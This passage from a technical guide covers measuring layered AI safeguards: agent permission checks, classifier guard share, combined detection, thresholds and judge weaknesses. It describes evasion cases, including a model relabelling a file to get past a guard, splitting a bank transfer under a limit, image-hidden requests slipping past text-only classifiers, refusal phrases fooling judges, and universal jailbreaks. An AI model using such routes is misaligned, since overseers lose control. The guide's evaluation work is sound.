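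Even a clean comparison of results with a check on and off can make a good check look useless. If the model never attempts the action the check is meant to block, switching the check off changes nothing, so the comparison can't show whether the check works. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) ran recorded sessions of four agents through a set of rules to see how often the rules would have fired. The rates were 3%, 3.5%, 24% and 24%, and switching the check on helped more where the rates were higher. The agent at 3% made wrongful changes in 23% of its runs, but nearly all of them were of kinds the rules don't cover. The researchers had decided in advance to skip the on-off comparison for any agent below 15%.

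### Sending the action straight to the check

A tester can also leave the model out. For the e-mail assistant, the tester writes the send command by hand and submits it by the same route as the model's commands. A message to ten outside addresses should go out, but one to eleven should not. The tester can then put the eleventh address in the blind-copy field, or use a single group address that forwards to two hundred people.

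This is the only one of the four tests in this section that exercises a mechanism no model attempt has triggered. The test needs to go through the mail tool because running the check's code in isolation shows only that the check returns the right result. It doesn't show that the mail tool calls the check every time, which was one of Anderson's requirements.

He and Yu tested a check on database failover, the switch from a main database to its standby copy, without using a language model. They wrote 13 scenarios, such as a standby copy that has gone offline, and ran each with 30 sets of parameters, which gave 390 trials for each version of the check. The full check let 150 actions through. Of these, 120 completed safely and 30 failed without changing anything. A simpler check, which looked only at the proposal and the requester's authority, let all 390 through, and 180 of them did harm.

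He and Yu also removed four parts of the full check one at a time. Three of the removals led to 30 harmful effects each. Each set of 30 repeats a single scenario with different parameters, so the results show what each part does but can't be used as a failure rate. The researchers built the scenarios around their own check, and they say that its result of zero harmful effects applies to those scenarios, not to deployment.

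The tester also needs permitted commands, to catch a check that blocks everything. *TACT-Bench* (2026) replayed 116 authorised calls through a rule-based check, which blocked none of them. Only 27 of the calls reached a rule, so only those 27 are evidence that the check avoids false blocks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses matched pairs in which only the permission for an operation changes.

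The prohibited commands should not all come from the check's own rule list. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) used some test commands written to match the patterns on its software's blocklist. Such commands can confirm that the software applies the list, but they can't reveal dangerous commands missing from it. The paper calls this conformance testing and makes no claim about effectiveness in the field.

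Testers can also check the tests by deliberately introducing faults into the check and seeing whether any test fails. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) includes such faults. It keeps the results separate from its benchmark of working agents, on the grounds that a good benchmark score can't make up for a check that breaks its specification.

### Changing the wording or the model

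If something outside the model enforces a ban, the effect rate should stay at zero when testers reword the task or replace the model. If the rate rises, the earlier zero rate depended at least partly on the model.

X reworded the office tasks in three ways. The violation rate under the constitution rose from zero in the main experiment to 1.7%, while the rate under the provenance guard stayed at zero. The reworded tasks may also have been harder, because the rate without any rule rose from 12.0% to 25.0%.

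Replacing the model can matter more. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the local guard's 22 violations, and Mistral Small 4 for the other 4. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had none. A developer who tested only those two models would have reported a perfect score for a guard with a serious gap.

The effect of written rules also varies between models. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting the policy in the prompt reduced violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 15 of 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51 of 60. A developer who switched from Sonnet to nano to save money would lose most of the protection, even with the same policy in the prompt.

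A stable result is weaker evidence than an unstable one. X also tested three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks where the rule strongly conflicted with the payoff. Violations occurred in 40.3% of these runs without a rule and in none with the constitution, although nothing enforced it. This test can therefore reveal missing enforcement but can't confirm that enforcement is present.

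### Intent, other routes and faulty checks

A recorded attempt shows that the model issued a prohibited command, but not why. A model that tries to send $2,000 because a user asked for it may have overlooked the transfer limit, although Yu and colleagues treat blocked calls as a sign of intent. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, found 572 calls without proper authorisation and 551 that did not fit the agent's tools. Nearly all of the 551 came from telecom agents calling tools that belonged to the customer's own device. A reader given only the total number of blocked calls could mistake these errors for defiance.

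One of X's examples looks more deliberate. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the current policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file so that its visible restriction disappeared, and then sent it to Beta. X cautions that showing deception or a stable trait would still need separate evidence. The prompt had told the model which label the guard checked, but had not told it to look for a loophole.

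A block stops only one call, and the model may then try another route, as it did in the 8 local-guard runs that ended in a violation after a block. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that models find other unsafe paths after a block. None of the 51 runs with a block under the provenance guard ended in a violation, and in 44 of them the model finished the task by permitted means.

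*AgentLTL* (2026) measured how often models repeat a call after a block and a warning. The highest rate for any of its layers of rules was 4.08%, and the rate for another layer was 0.16%. These rates cover only repetitions of the same call, so they would miss an agent that got the same result with a different tool. In Yu and colleagues' bank, the model split the $2,000 without first being blocked, and a check on the size of each transfer would have allowed both halves. Testers therefore need to follow each run to its end and look for the prohibited result as well as the prohibited command.

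Finally, a guarantee by design still depends on the implementation. He and Yu's guarantee holds only if every action goes through their gateway, only the gateway has the credentials for the database, and its code is correct. Such code is easy to get wrong. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop and approval functions of six widely used agent frameworks and found several ways these functions can fail. The researchers also compared a formal model of their own repair with its code over 12 million operations and found two defects.

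The local guard's code worked as designed, but it relied on the wrong record, the file's current label. The agent could change that label by reformatting or relabelling the file, so in Anderson's terms the mechanism was not tamper-proof. All 22 violations came from scenarios where the agent could do this. A tester who tried to send a correctly labelled file to Beta would have seen the guard block it and might have stopped testing. To find the gap, the tester would have had to relabel the file before sending it.

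## Which layer produced the refusals

A log of an agent's attempted actions shows whether the model or a check prevented the harm. Evaluators can learn the same about a chatbot's answers by counting the classifier's refusals separately from the model's, and they usually already have the data to do this.

A request that an input classifier blocks never reaches the model, so no request can produce both a block and a refusal by the model. An evaluator can count the blocks by searching the stored responses for the exact block message, and then have a judge count the refusals among the other responses. *0%, 45%, or 99%* uses these two counts to calculate the *guard share*, the classifier's part of all refusals:

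guard share = classifier blocks / (classifier blocks + model refusals)

In the earlier example of two systems that are both 98% safe, the guard share is 92% for A (900 of 980) and 10% for B (100 of 980).

The search has to match the classifier's fixed message exactly, because a search for wording that resembles a refusal would also find the model's own refusals. If there is no fixed message because flagged requests go to a weaker model, as they can with Claude Fable 5, the developer has to log the classifier's decisions instead. With an output classifier, the evaluator needs to keep the model's drafts, since a draft that the classifier replaced may already have been a refusal.

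### The same classifier at 0%, 41–45% and 99%

The researchers applied this method to WildGuard, a classifier that reads only text. They placed it in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two models that accept both text and images. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so no provider's hidden filter could add refusals. Each row below is based on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. In some rows, the requests were disguised as programming tasks or formal logic problems.

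| What WildGuard read | Model and disguise | Blocks | Model refusals | Guard share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder (the request was in an image) | InternVL3, none | 0 | 91 | 0% | 7% |
| | Pixtral, none | 0 | 36 | 0% | 59% |
| The disguised text, as an attacker would send it | InternVL3, programming | 28 | 34 | 45% | 48% |
| | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 25% |
| | Pixtral, programming | 28 | 35 | 44% | 44% |
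| | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 31% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | All four combinations | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

The researchers point out that a results table would describe all three settings identically, because the classifier, the models, the source of the prompts and the judge are the same. However, giving WildGuard the plain request raised total refusals to 99, from between 62 and 74, so a remark in the paper's appendix that the total stays nearly the same doesn't match its own counts. A reader who saw only the higher total would probably credit it to better detection.

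The image setting differs from the others both in what WildGuard read and in its use of undisguised requests. The fair comparison for its 0% is the same plain requests sent as text, all 100 of which WildGuard blocked.

The middle figures depend on what counts as a refusal. With InternVL3 and the programming disguise, 13 of the model's 34 refusals also contained content that the harm judge rated harmful, as when a model declines and then partly answers. Excluding such responses changes the classifier's share of refusals from 41–45% to 43–57%. The researchers' conclusion that the classifier produced a minority of the refusals is therefore less secure than the large differences between the three settings.

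This analysis was chosen after the data were collected, which would normally be a reason for caution, but two predictions were then registered and both held on 20 new combinations. In a repeat of the experiment with disguised text, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 requests when it read what the attacker sent and 98 when it read the plain request.

### What the classifier was given to read

The result was 0% because WildGuard never received the requests that were in images. The words in the images were readable, but the evaluation software removes images before it calls a text-only classifier. The remaining text contained only an instruction to answer the question shown in the image.

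A test with harmless requests confirmed that this wasn't ordinary inaccuracy. WildGuard and a second text-only classifier, Llama Guard 3, blocked none of 100 harmful requests in images, none of 100 ordinary harmless ones, and none of 100 harmless ones chosen because they look suspicious. When the requests were in text, both classifiers blocked far more harmful ones than harmless ones.

GuardReasoner-VL, a classifier that also reads images, blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests whether they arrived as text or as images. When the requests were images and InternVL3 ran behind this classifier, the judge counted all 100 responses as refusals. With a text-only classifier instead, the judge counted 91. The researchers call these totals nearly indistinguishable, which overstates their similarity, since a gap of nine in 100 is unlikely to be chance. GuardReasoner-VL had produced 99 of its system's refusals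 and the text-only classifier none, but someone comparing only the totals would probably conclude that one classifier was slightly better than the other.

An attacker can put a request in an image, so a deployed system can have a guard share of 0%. The 99% can't occur in deployment, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't send the plain version too. Evaluators produce that figure themselves, possibly without noticing. An evaluation has to give the judge the plain request, so that it can tell whether the attack succeeded, and send the disguised text to the model. If the software has a single field for "the prompt", the classifier may receive the plain request instead of the disguised text, and the run will still finish normally and give an impressive result.

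The researchers read the code of four other evaluation frameworks and a widely used benchmark to see how easily this could happen. The benchmark stores both texts side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result that the error had inflated, so their evidence shows a risk of the error but does not yet show that it is widespread.

The same error can affect defences that don't block anything. ECSO, for instance, has the model judge its own answer. If the model judges the answer harmful, ECSO has it describe the attached image and then write a new answer without seeing the image. With no image attached, ECSO does nothing. In a test of a small Gemini model with the programming disguise and an irrelevant image, ECSO seemed to lower attack success by 63 percentage points when its internal prompts contained the plain request. It lowered attack success by 3 points when they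 contained the text the attacker had sent.

The researchers had predicted that the judging step would explain this kind of gap, but it didn't. On Pixtral, the attack succeeded 52% of the time when every step received the attacker's text. The rate was 49% when only the judging step received the plain request, and 26% when only the step that writes the new answer did. The plain request therefore hardly improved ECSO's ability to detect the attack. The model refused more often because the final step's prompt stated the harmful question openly, which the attacker had deliberately avoided.

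### Refusals produced and harm prevented

Guard share divides up the refusals that a system gave. It doesn't show how many harmful answers the classifier prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. The on-off comparison described earlier can measure that:

marginal contribution = attack success rate without the layer − attack success rate with it

If the classifier passes on unblocked requests unchanged, its marginal contribution is the share of requests that it blocks *and* that the model would have answered harmfully. *0%, 45%, or 99%* includes the figures needed to compare this contribution with guard share for undisguised requests.

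| Classifier and model | Request arrives as | Guard share | Attack success without → with classifier | Marginal contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, Pixtral | Text | 100% | 45% → 0% | 45 |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | Image | 0% | 60% → 59% | 1 |
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | Text | 100% | 5% → 0% | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | Text | 84% | 5% → 5% | 0 |

WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests, whether it was placed in front of Pixtral or InternVL3. This lowered attack success by 45 points for Pixtral but only 5 for InternVL3, which gave few harmful answers even without a classifier. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests in front of InternVL3 but did not measurably change attack success. Attack success varied by up to 10 points (median 2) when the researchers repeated tests on different days, so the small differences are rough, but the 45-point drop is far outside that range.

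The disguised requests fall between these extremes. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, so between a third and two thirds of its blocks seem to have prevented a harmful answer. Evaluators who gave WildGuard the plain request would have reported a fall of 38 to 59 points.

A layer can also prevent a lot of harm without refusing anything. SemanticSmooth rewords each prompt in several ways and chooses among the model's answers by majority vote. With InternVL3 and the programming disguise, it lowered attack success from 57% to 2%. It never blocks a request, so counting block messages would give it a guard share of 0% despite this reduction.

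Neither measure accounts for harmless requests, so a classifier that blocks everything has a guard share of 100% and the largest possible marginal contribution. GuardReasoner-VL had good results on images, but it also blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests in images and 81 of the 100 harmless ones that look suspicious.

A layer can be useful even if turning it on makes only a small difference, as with the permission checks in the previous section. WildGuard might add much more than 5 points if someone found a way past InternVL3's trained refusals.

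The layers' marginal contributions needn't add up to the protection they give together, because each layer's contribution depends on the other layers. Suppose a classifier and a model would each stop the same 90 requests out of 100. Removing either one leaves attack success at 10%, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, but removing both raises attack success to 100%.

### The order of the layers decides the credit

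In that example, guard share depends entirely on which layer acts first. All 90 refusals would be attributed to an input classifier, but none to an output classifier, because the model would already have refused before the classifier checked the draft.

The same thing happens when two checks inspect an agent's actions in turn. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a system that checks the actions an AI agent proposes to take on cloud servers. A rule-based permission check blocks violations such as deleting a live database. A consistency check then compares the agent's stated reason with the system's readings and rejects, for example, an emergency shutdown for overheating when the temperature is normal. The paper reports that, of 2,500 unsafe proposals, the rules blocked 2,325 (93%) and the consistency check rejected the remaining 175 (7%).

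The 93% measures what the rules catch by themselves, because He and Yu credited them with everything they blocked. The 7% is only the share that the rules missed, so it doesn't measure the strength of the consistency check. By itself, that check might catch anything from 175 of the proposals to all 2,500. If it could catch 2,000 and He and Yu had counted its rejections first, they would have reported 2,000 for the consistency check and 500 for the rules, with the same two checks and the same total of 100%.

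This matters if somebody later has to weaken or remove the rules, perhaps because they block too much legitimate work. That person can't tell from the published figures whether the consistency check would catch nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The remedy is to run both checks on every proposal and record both results, even after one check has blocked it. This would have taken very little time here, because the rules take a median of 6.8 milliseconds and the consistency check takes 2.3. The same kind of record shows how much two classifiers overlap.

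The perfect total is weak evidence about either check, because He and Yu describe their unsafe proposals as "context-inconsistent or unsafe", which closely matches what the two checks look for.

### Filters that the evaluator did not install

An evaluator has to know about every layer to identify correctly which ones produced the refusals. That can be difficult when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may have filters of its own.

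*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested agents that handle emergency reports and can dispatch responders or send public alerts. It ran each model under three conditions: no added defence, instructions to be cautious, and a defence that sends suspicious tool calls to a person. The attack success rate against GPT-5 was 0% in all three. However, the study ran GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter rejected 11 to 15 of the adversarial prompts in each condition before they reached the model.

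As a result, the 0% rests on as few as 12 runs in which an attack reached GPT-5. If GPT-5's true failure rate were 22%, 12 independent runs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures. The filter was also active in the condition with no added defence, so that condition can't serve as a clean baseline for measuring what any other defence adds.

The filter blocked some genuine emergencies too, so Yusuf and colleagues report one failure rate for the emergencies that reached the model and another for all of them. With the defence that sends suspicious calls to a person, GPT-5 failed to act on 37.5% of the emergencies it received, and the whole system failed on 44.4% of all emergencies. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 8 and 4 of 9, so the difference is probably a single case. Reporting both rates is still useful because the first measures the model's behaviour, while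 the second measures how often people who need help don't get it.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* reports a similar filter in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's service returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of the prompts with the programming disguise, whichever defence the researchers had added. Their software counted empty responses as refusals, so subtracting the known blocks from all refusals would have wrongly attributed the filter's blocks to the model. The researchers left these results out of their analysis of ECSO. An evaluator who wants to keep such results needs a third count for empty responses and errors.

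### What outsiders can infer

An outside tester doesn't know a system's block message, but the form of a response often gives some indication of which layer produced it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models that can both read and produce text and images. They recorded a *system-level refusal* when a request returned an error or no output, and a *model-level refusal* when the model wrote that it was declining. To find model-level refusals, they searched the first 20 characters of each response for phrases such as "I cannot", and checked by hand that the list of phrases was sufficient.

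When asked for text, GPT-5 refused mostly at the model level and Gemini 2.5 mostly at the system level. When asked for an image, both refused only at the system level. A change in the provider's filters might therefore affect Gemini's text refusals much more than GPT-5's. Readers could not tell this from a single refusal rate for each system.

These categories describe what a refusal looks like, which isn't always a reliable guide to its source. If a filter returns a polite sentence, this method counts it as a refusal by the model. An error message also doesn't show whether an input or output classifier caused it.

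Testers can identify the layer more accurately if they use more than the wording of the refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used status codes, response times and style to distinguish classifier blocks from model refusals. Their average F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means finding every block with no false alarms. They first had to probe each system to learn its typical responses, whereas a developer can find the exact answer in its own logs.

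Prompts and answers alone support much weaker conclusions about the layers. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, used only these to try to find the weak layer in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They assumed that each system has four checkpoints, with one for forbidden wording and one for harmful intent at both the input and the output. They designed 13 kinds of attack, each meant to get past a particular checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests.

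Dhahbi and Thimmaraju scored the attacks with a weighted success rate that gives partial credit for partly harmful answers. Attacks aimed at the output checkpoints scored 72% to 79%, while attacks aimed at the wording check on the input scored 13%. They conclude that output defences are the weakest.

Attack scores don't show which layer produced the refusals. An attack aimed at an output classifier also has to get past any input classifier and the model's trained refusal. If it fails, any of these layers may have stopped it, and if it succeeds, they have all failed. A high score could mean that the output classifier is weak, that the system has no output classifier, or that the model didn't recognise the request as harmful and the output classifier missed it for the same reason.

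Dhahbi and Thimmaraju present the four checkpoints as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the providers' actual mechanisms are proprietary. Their tests give evidence of which kinds of attack work against the complete products. To find out which layer needs repair, a developer could run the same 13 kinds of attack internally and record each layer's verdict on every prompt.

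## What classifier results measure, alone and together

Developers who record every classifier's verdict on every test case, as OpenAI did for two layers of its image generator, can calculate four measures. Each is a share of the same set of harmful items:

- *Standalone detection* is the share that one layer catches, whether or not another layer catches it too. It is that layer's recall.
- *Incremental detection* is the share that one layer catches and the others miss.
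- *Combined detection* is the share that at least one layer catches.
- The *undetected remainder* is the share that every layer misses.

With two layers, combined detection equals the standalone detection of one plus the incremental detection of the other.

### The ChatGPT Images 2.0 test

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a prompt layer, which checks a request before the model draws anything, and an image layer, which checks the image before the user sees it. OpenAI wrote prompts to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. A grader run with high reasoning effort judged the images, and OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements. It then counted how many of the violating images each layer caught. The prompt layer can't have blocked these images during the test, because OpenAI counts that layer's catches among finished images.

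The test produced 3,112 images in standard mode. In thinking mode, the same prompts produced so few violations that OpenAI ran them again, for 6,944 images in all, to measure recall more accurately.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer, standalone | 598 (87.3% of violating images) | 357 (76.9%) |
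| Prompt layer, standalone | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image layer, incremental | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt layer, incremental | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Combined | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Undetected | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output | 3,085 (99.1% of all images) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

OpenAI's table has every row except the image layer's incremental detection, which is the combined count minus the prompt layer's count.

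The standalone counts can't be added together. In standard mode they sum to 1,127, far more than the 685 violating images, because 469 images were caught by both layers and are counted twice. Standalone detection measures the protection a layer would give if the other one failed. Incremental detection measures the protection the system would lose without that layer. In standard mode, the prompt layer has high standalone detection (77.2%) but low incremental detection (8.8%), because the image layer caught most of the same images. In the real product the prompt layer acts first, so a log would show 529 blocks by the prompt layer and 129 by the image layer, the same ordering effect that distorts guard share.

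### How two different systems reach 99%

OpenAI counts an output as safe if the grader found no violation or if a layer caught the violation. The rest is the residual, the harm that gets through the whole system. As a share of all images, it is the violation rate multiplied by the undetected remainder:

- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

The gap of 0.03 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the two modes reach these similar results in different ways, and the same counts show how many violating images would reach users if a layer stopped working.

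| What fails | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Prompt layer | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Image layer | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Both layers | 22.0% | 6.7% |

Losing both layers would multiply the residual by 25 in standard mode and by 8 in thinking mode. Such a loss is plausible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that during the development and red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, bugs in the surrounding infrastructure created effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

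OpenAI argues that the higher violation rate is not a weakness in the standard mode's end-to-end safety, because classifiers strongly protect that mode. This argument is fair as long as the classifiers work.

The figures of 96.1% and 87.5% also do not show that the classifiers are worse in thinking mode, because a classifier's recall depends on the model it protects. OpenAI trained that mode to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture, which removes many violations before the image layer checks the picture. The remaining violations probably come from requests that are harder to recognise, and the prompt layer's recall did fall the most. This fits Karne's earlier finding that monitors catch more of the requests a model refuses than of those it answers. Improving the model can therefore lower the classifier's recall.

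OpenAI's card does a lot right. It gives counts as well as percentages, reports results for both layers on the same images, and warns that the prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. A reader can use the counts to calculate the failure table above and how strongly the two layers' misses are correlated.

The 0.9% figure does not measure how often a determined user would succeed, because the prompts were fixed and nobody reworded a blocked request to get round the layer that had blocked it. The 6,944 images are also not all independent tests, because OpenAI reused the same prompts in thinking mode.

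The most important missing figure is a false-positive rate. In standard mode, the grader found no violation in 2,427 images. All of them count as safe output whether or not a classifier blocked them, so a system that blocked every image would score 100%.

### Thresholds, false positives and base rates

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks an item. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A recall figure reported without a threshold therefore describes the classifier at one unspecified setting and doesn't show the trade-off between recall and false positives.

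Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured detectors at thresholds that block 1%, 5% and 10% of harmless prompts. One of their tests has 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". A simple model based on word frequencies did well at ranking them: a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt 92% of the time. It caught 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, 54% at 5%, and only 23% at 1%. (With 339 harmless prompts, 1% is about three prompts, so the last figure is rough.)

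The results also depended heavily on the test set. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, caught no attacks in this test at the 1% setting. On a more conventional set of injection prompts, it outperformed the researchers' own models in the comparison at the same setting.

A threshold's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of real requests that are attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks. The first three rows below apply the word-frequency model's rates to that traffic. The last row is an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

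| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 54 | 4,995 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 23 | 999 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% (better classifier) | 90 | 100 | 47% |

At the 1% setting, about 96% of blocks would have been correct in the original test, where half the prompts were attacks, but only 2.3% are correct in this traffic. Even the better classifier blocks slightly more harmless requests than attacks. If only 10 requests in 100,000 were attacks, 8% of its blocks would be correct.

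The first three rows are pessimistic, because most real requests don't resemble attacks as closely as those test prompts did. The choice of harmless items can change the result greatly, as it did for the image-reading classifier in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends estimating false positives for the deployment's own traffic. It also recommends reporting the share of correct blocks across a plausible range of base rates, since developers rarely know the base rate precisely.

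Some classifiers leave little room to choose a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that reasons before it gives a verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were practically zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change little. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A threshold can also go out of date when the protected model changes. Some classifiers are *probes*, which read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself, and updating the model changes those numbers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore compares a probe's false-positive rate before and after an update, with the threshold unchanged, and counts the probe as damaged if the rate has at least doubled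 or fallen by at least half.

A report that gives a combined detection rate also needs to give the combined false-positive rate, because two classifiers that each block 1% of harmless requests may together block up to 2%. Karne's best pair of monitors let through 108 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, while the best single monitor let through 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless chats and the single monitor flagged 1%. With its threshold loosened to flag 1.8% as well, the single monitor let through 116. Most of the improvement (37 of the 45 additional requests stopped) therefore came from flagging more chats, which the developer could have done without a second monitor.

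### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

False positives do less harm when the first classifier doesn't make the final decision. In the production design that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a probe screens every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time rather than causing a refusal.

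Anthropic tested the system on production traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a safeguard runs alongside the product but does not act. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system would therefore have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

Anthropic's public summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but it is a share of all traffic. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the researchers' comparison used their own version of that older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that version is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused a smaller share of traffic than the final one.

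| Design | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

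The final system's clearest gain is that it needs less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, whereas the original classifiers added 23.7%.

The red-team result is good but less certain. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each scoring at least half as well for detail as an undefended model's. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight, so the one high-risk attack must have got six or seven. One success in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate of the four designs. But at the older design's rate, the same number of queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If such attacks occur independently, there would still have been a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The designs also protected different models, though the researchers expect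 this to matter little.

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across the target questions, also depends on who the testers are. Participants in the bounty programme found none that got full answers to every question from the two-stage design without a probe. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

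All these attack counts describe a whole system, because an attacker also had to get past the model's trained refusals. Anthropic has measured what its first generation of classifiers added to the model. They reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone.

### A judge with the classifier's blind spots

Recall is only as accurate as the judgement of which items are harmful. If a judge misses a harmful item, the calculation leaves it out, so recall doesn't fall if the classifier misses it too.

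Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful answers, and 200 of them begin with a refusal but then give the harmful content anyway. The classifier catches 40 of these 200 and 760 of the other 800, so its recall is 80%. The judge also mistakes 160 of the 200 for refusals, the same 160 that the classifier missed. It finds 840 harmful answers, of which the classifier caught 800, so the developer reports a recall of 95%. If the judge had missed 160 harmful answers at random, the estimate would have stayed close to 80%.

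Real classifiers have this weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They tested nine classifiers from six families. For each classifier, they counted the harmful responses it had originally caught but judged harmless after they added at least one of three refusal phrases at the beginning.

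WildGuard initially caught only 67.4% of harmful responses. Adding a polite opening made it miss more than half of those, or 37.7% of all harmful responses. Neutral additions, such as a sentence about the capital of France, changed the verdict in only 0.7% of cases.

The likely cause is the training data. Developers often produce harmless examples with a safety-trained model, which refuses harmful prompts, and harmful examples with one without safety training. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "harmless". A classifier can do well on such data by learning that refusals are safe. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses were fooled in only about 5% of cases, hardly more often than by the neutral sentences. This fits the explanation, though the classifiers also differed in other ways. Feng and colleagues also reduced WildGuard's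 figure to 2.9% without retraining it, by switching off the internal components most associated with the error.

Models can produce such responses without an attacker. Some of InternVL3's refusals in the previous section also contained harmful content, and a judge with WildGuard's weakness might have missed it.

The same model can serve as both a classifier and a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with those of four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, which developers also use as a classifier. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, so the result doesn't mean that judges perform near chance on ordinary cases.

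Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because for several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In the image test, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements from its grader, which removes occasional errors but not those the grader makes every time. The card doesn't compare the grader with human reviewers, so the 96.1% and 87.5% are recall relative to that grader. Both figures could be too low, because if the grader wrongly marks a harmless image as a violation, a classifier that correctly allows it is scored as missing a violation.

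Developers can test a judge for one known weakness with little effort by repeating Feng and colleagues' experiment, in which a refusal is added to answers that people have labelled harmful to see whether the judge's verdict changes. To find unknown weaknesses, people have to label a large random sample of the items that the judge passed. In thinking mode, OpenAI's grader found no violation in 6,480 images. If reviewers checked a random 300 of them and found no violations, the true violation rate across all 6,480 could still be about 1%, or about 65 images, which is more than the 58 that OpenAI counted as undetected.

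## Whether the layers fail on the same inputs

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten safety techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. The paper then considers whether such techniques might share causes of failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same multiplication and complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

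Multiplying the layers' miss rates is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a request that one layer misses is no more likely than any other request to get past the second layer.

### The formula for two layers

When two layers judge the same input, the share of harmful requests that both miss is exactly

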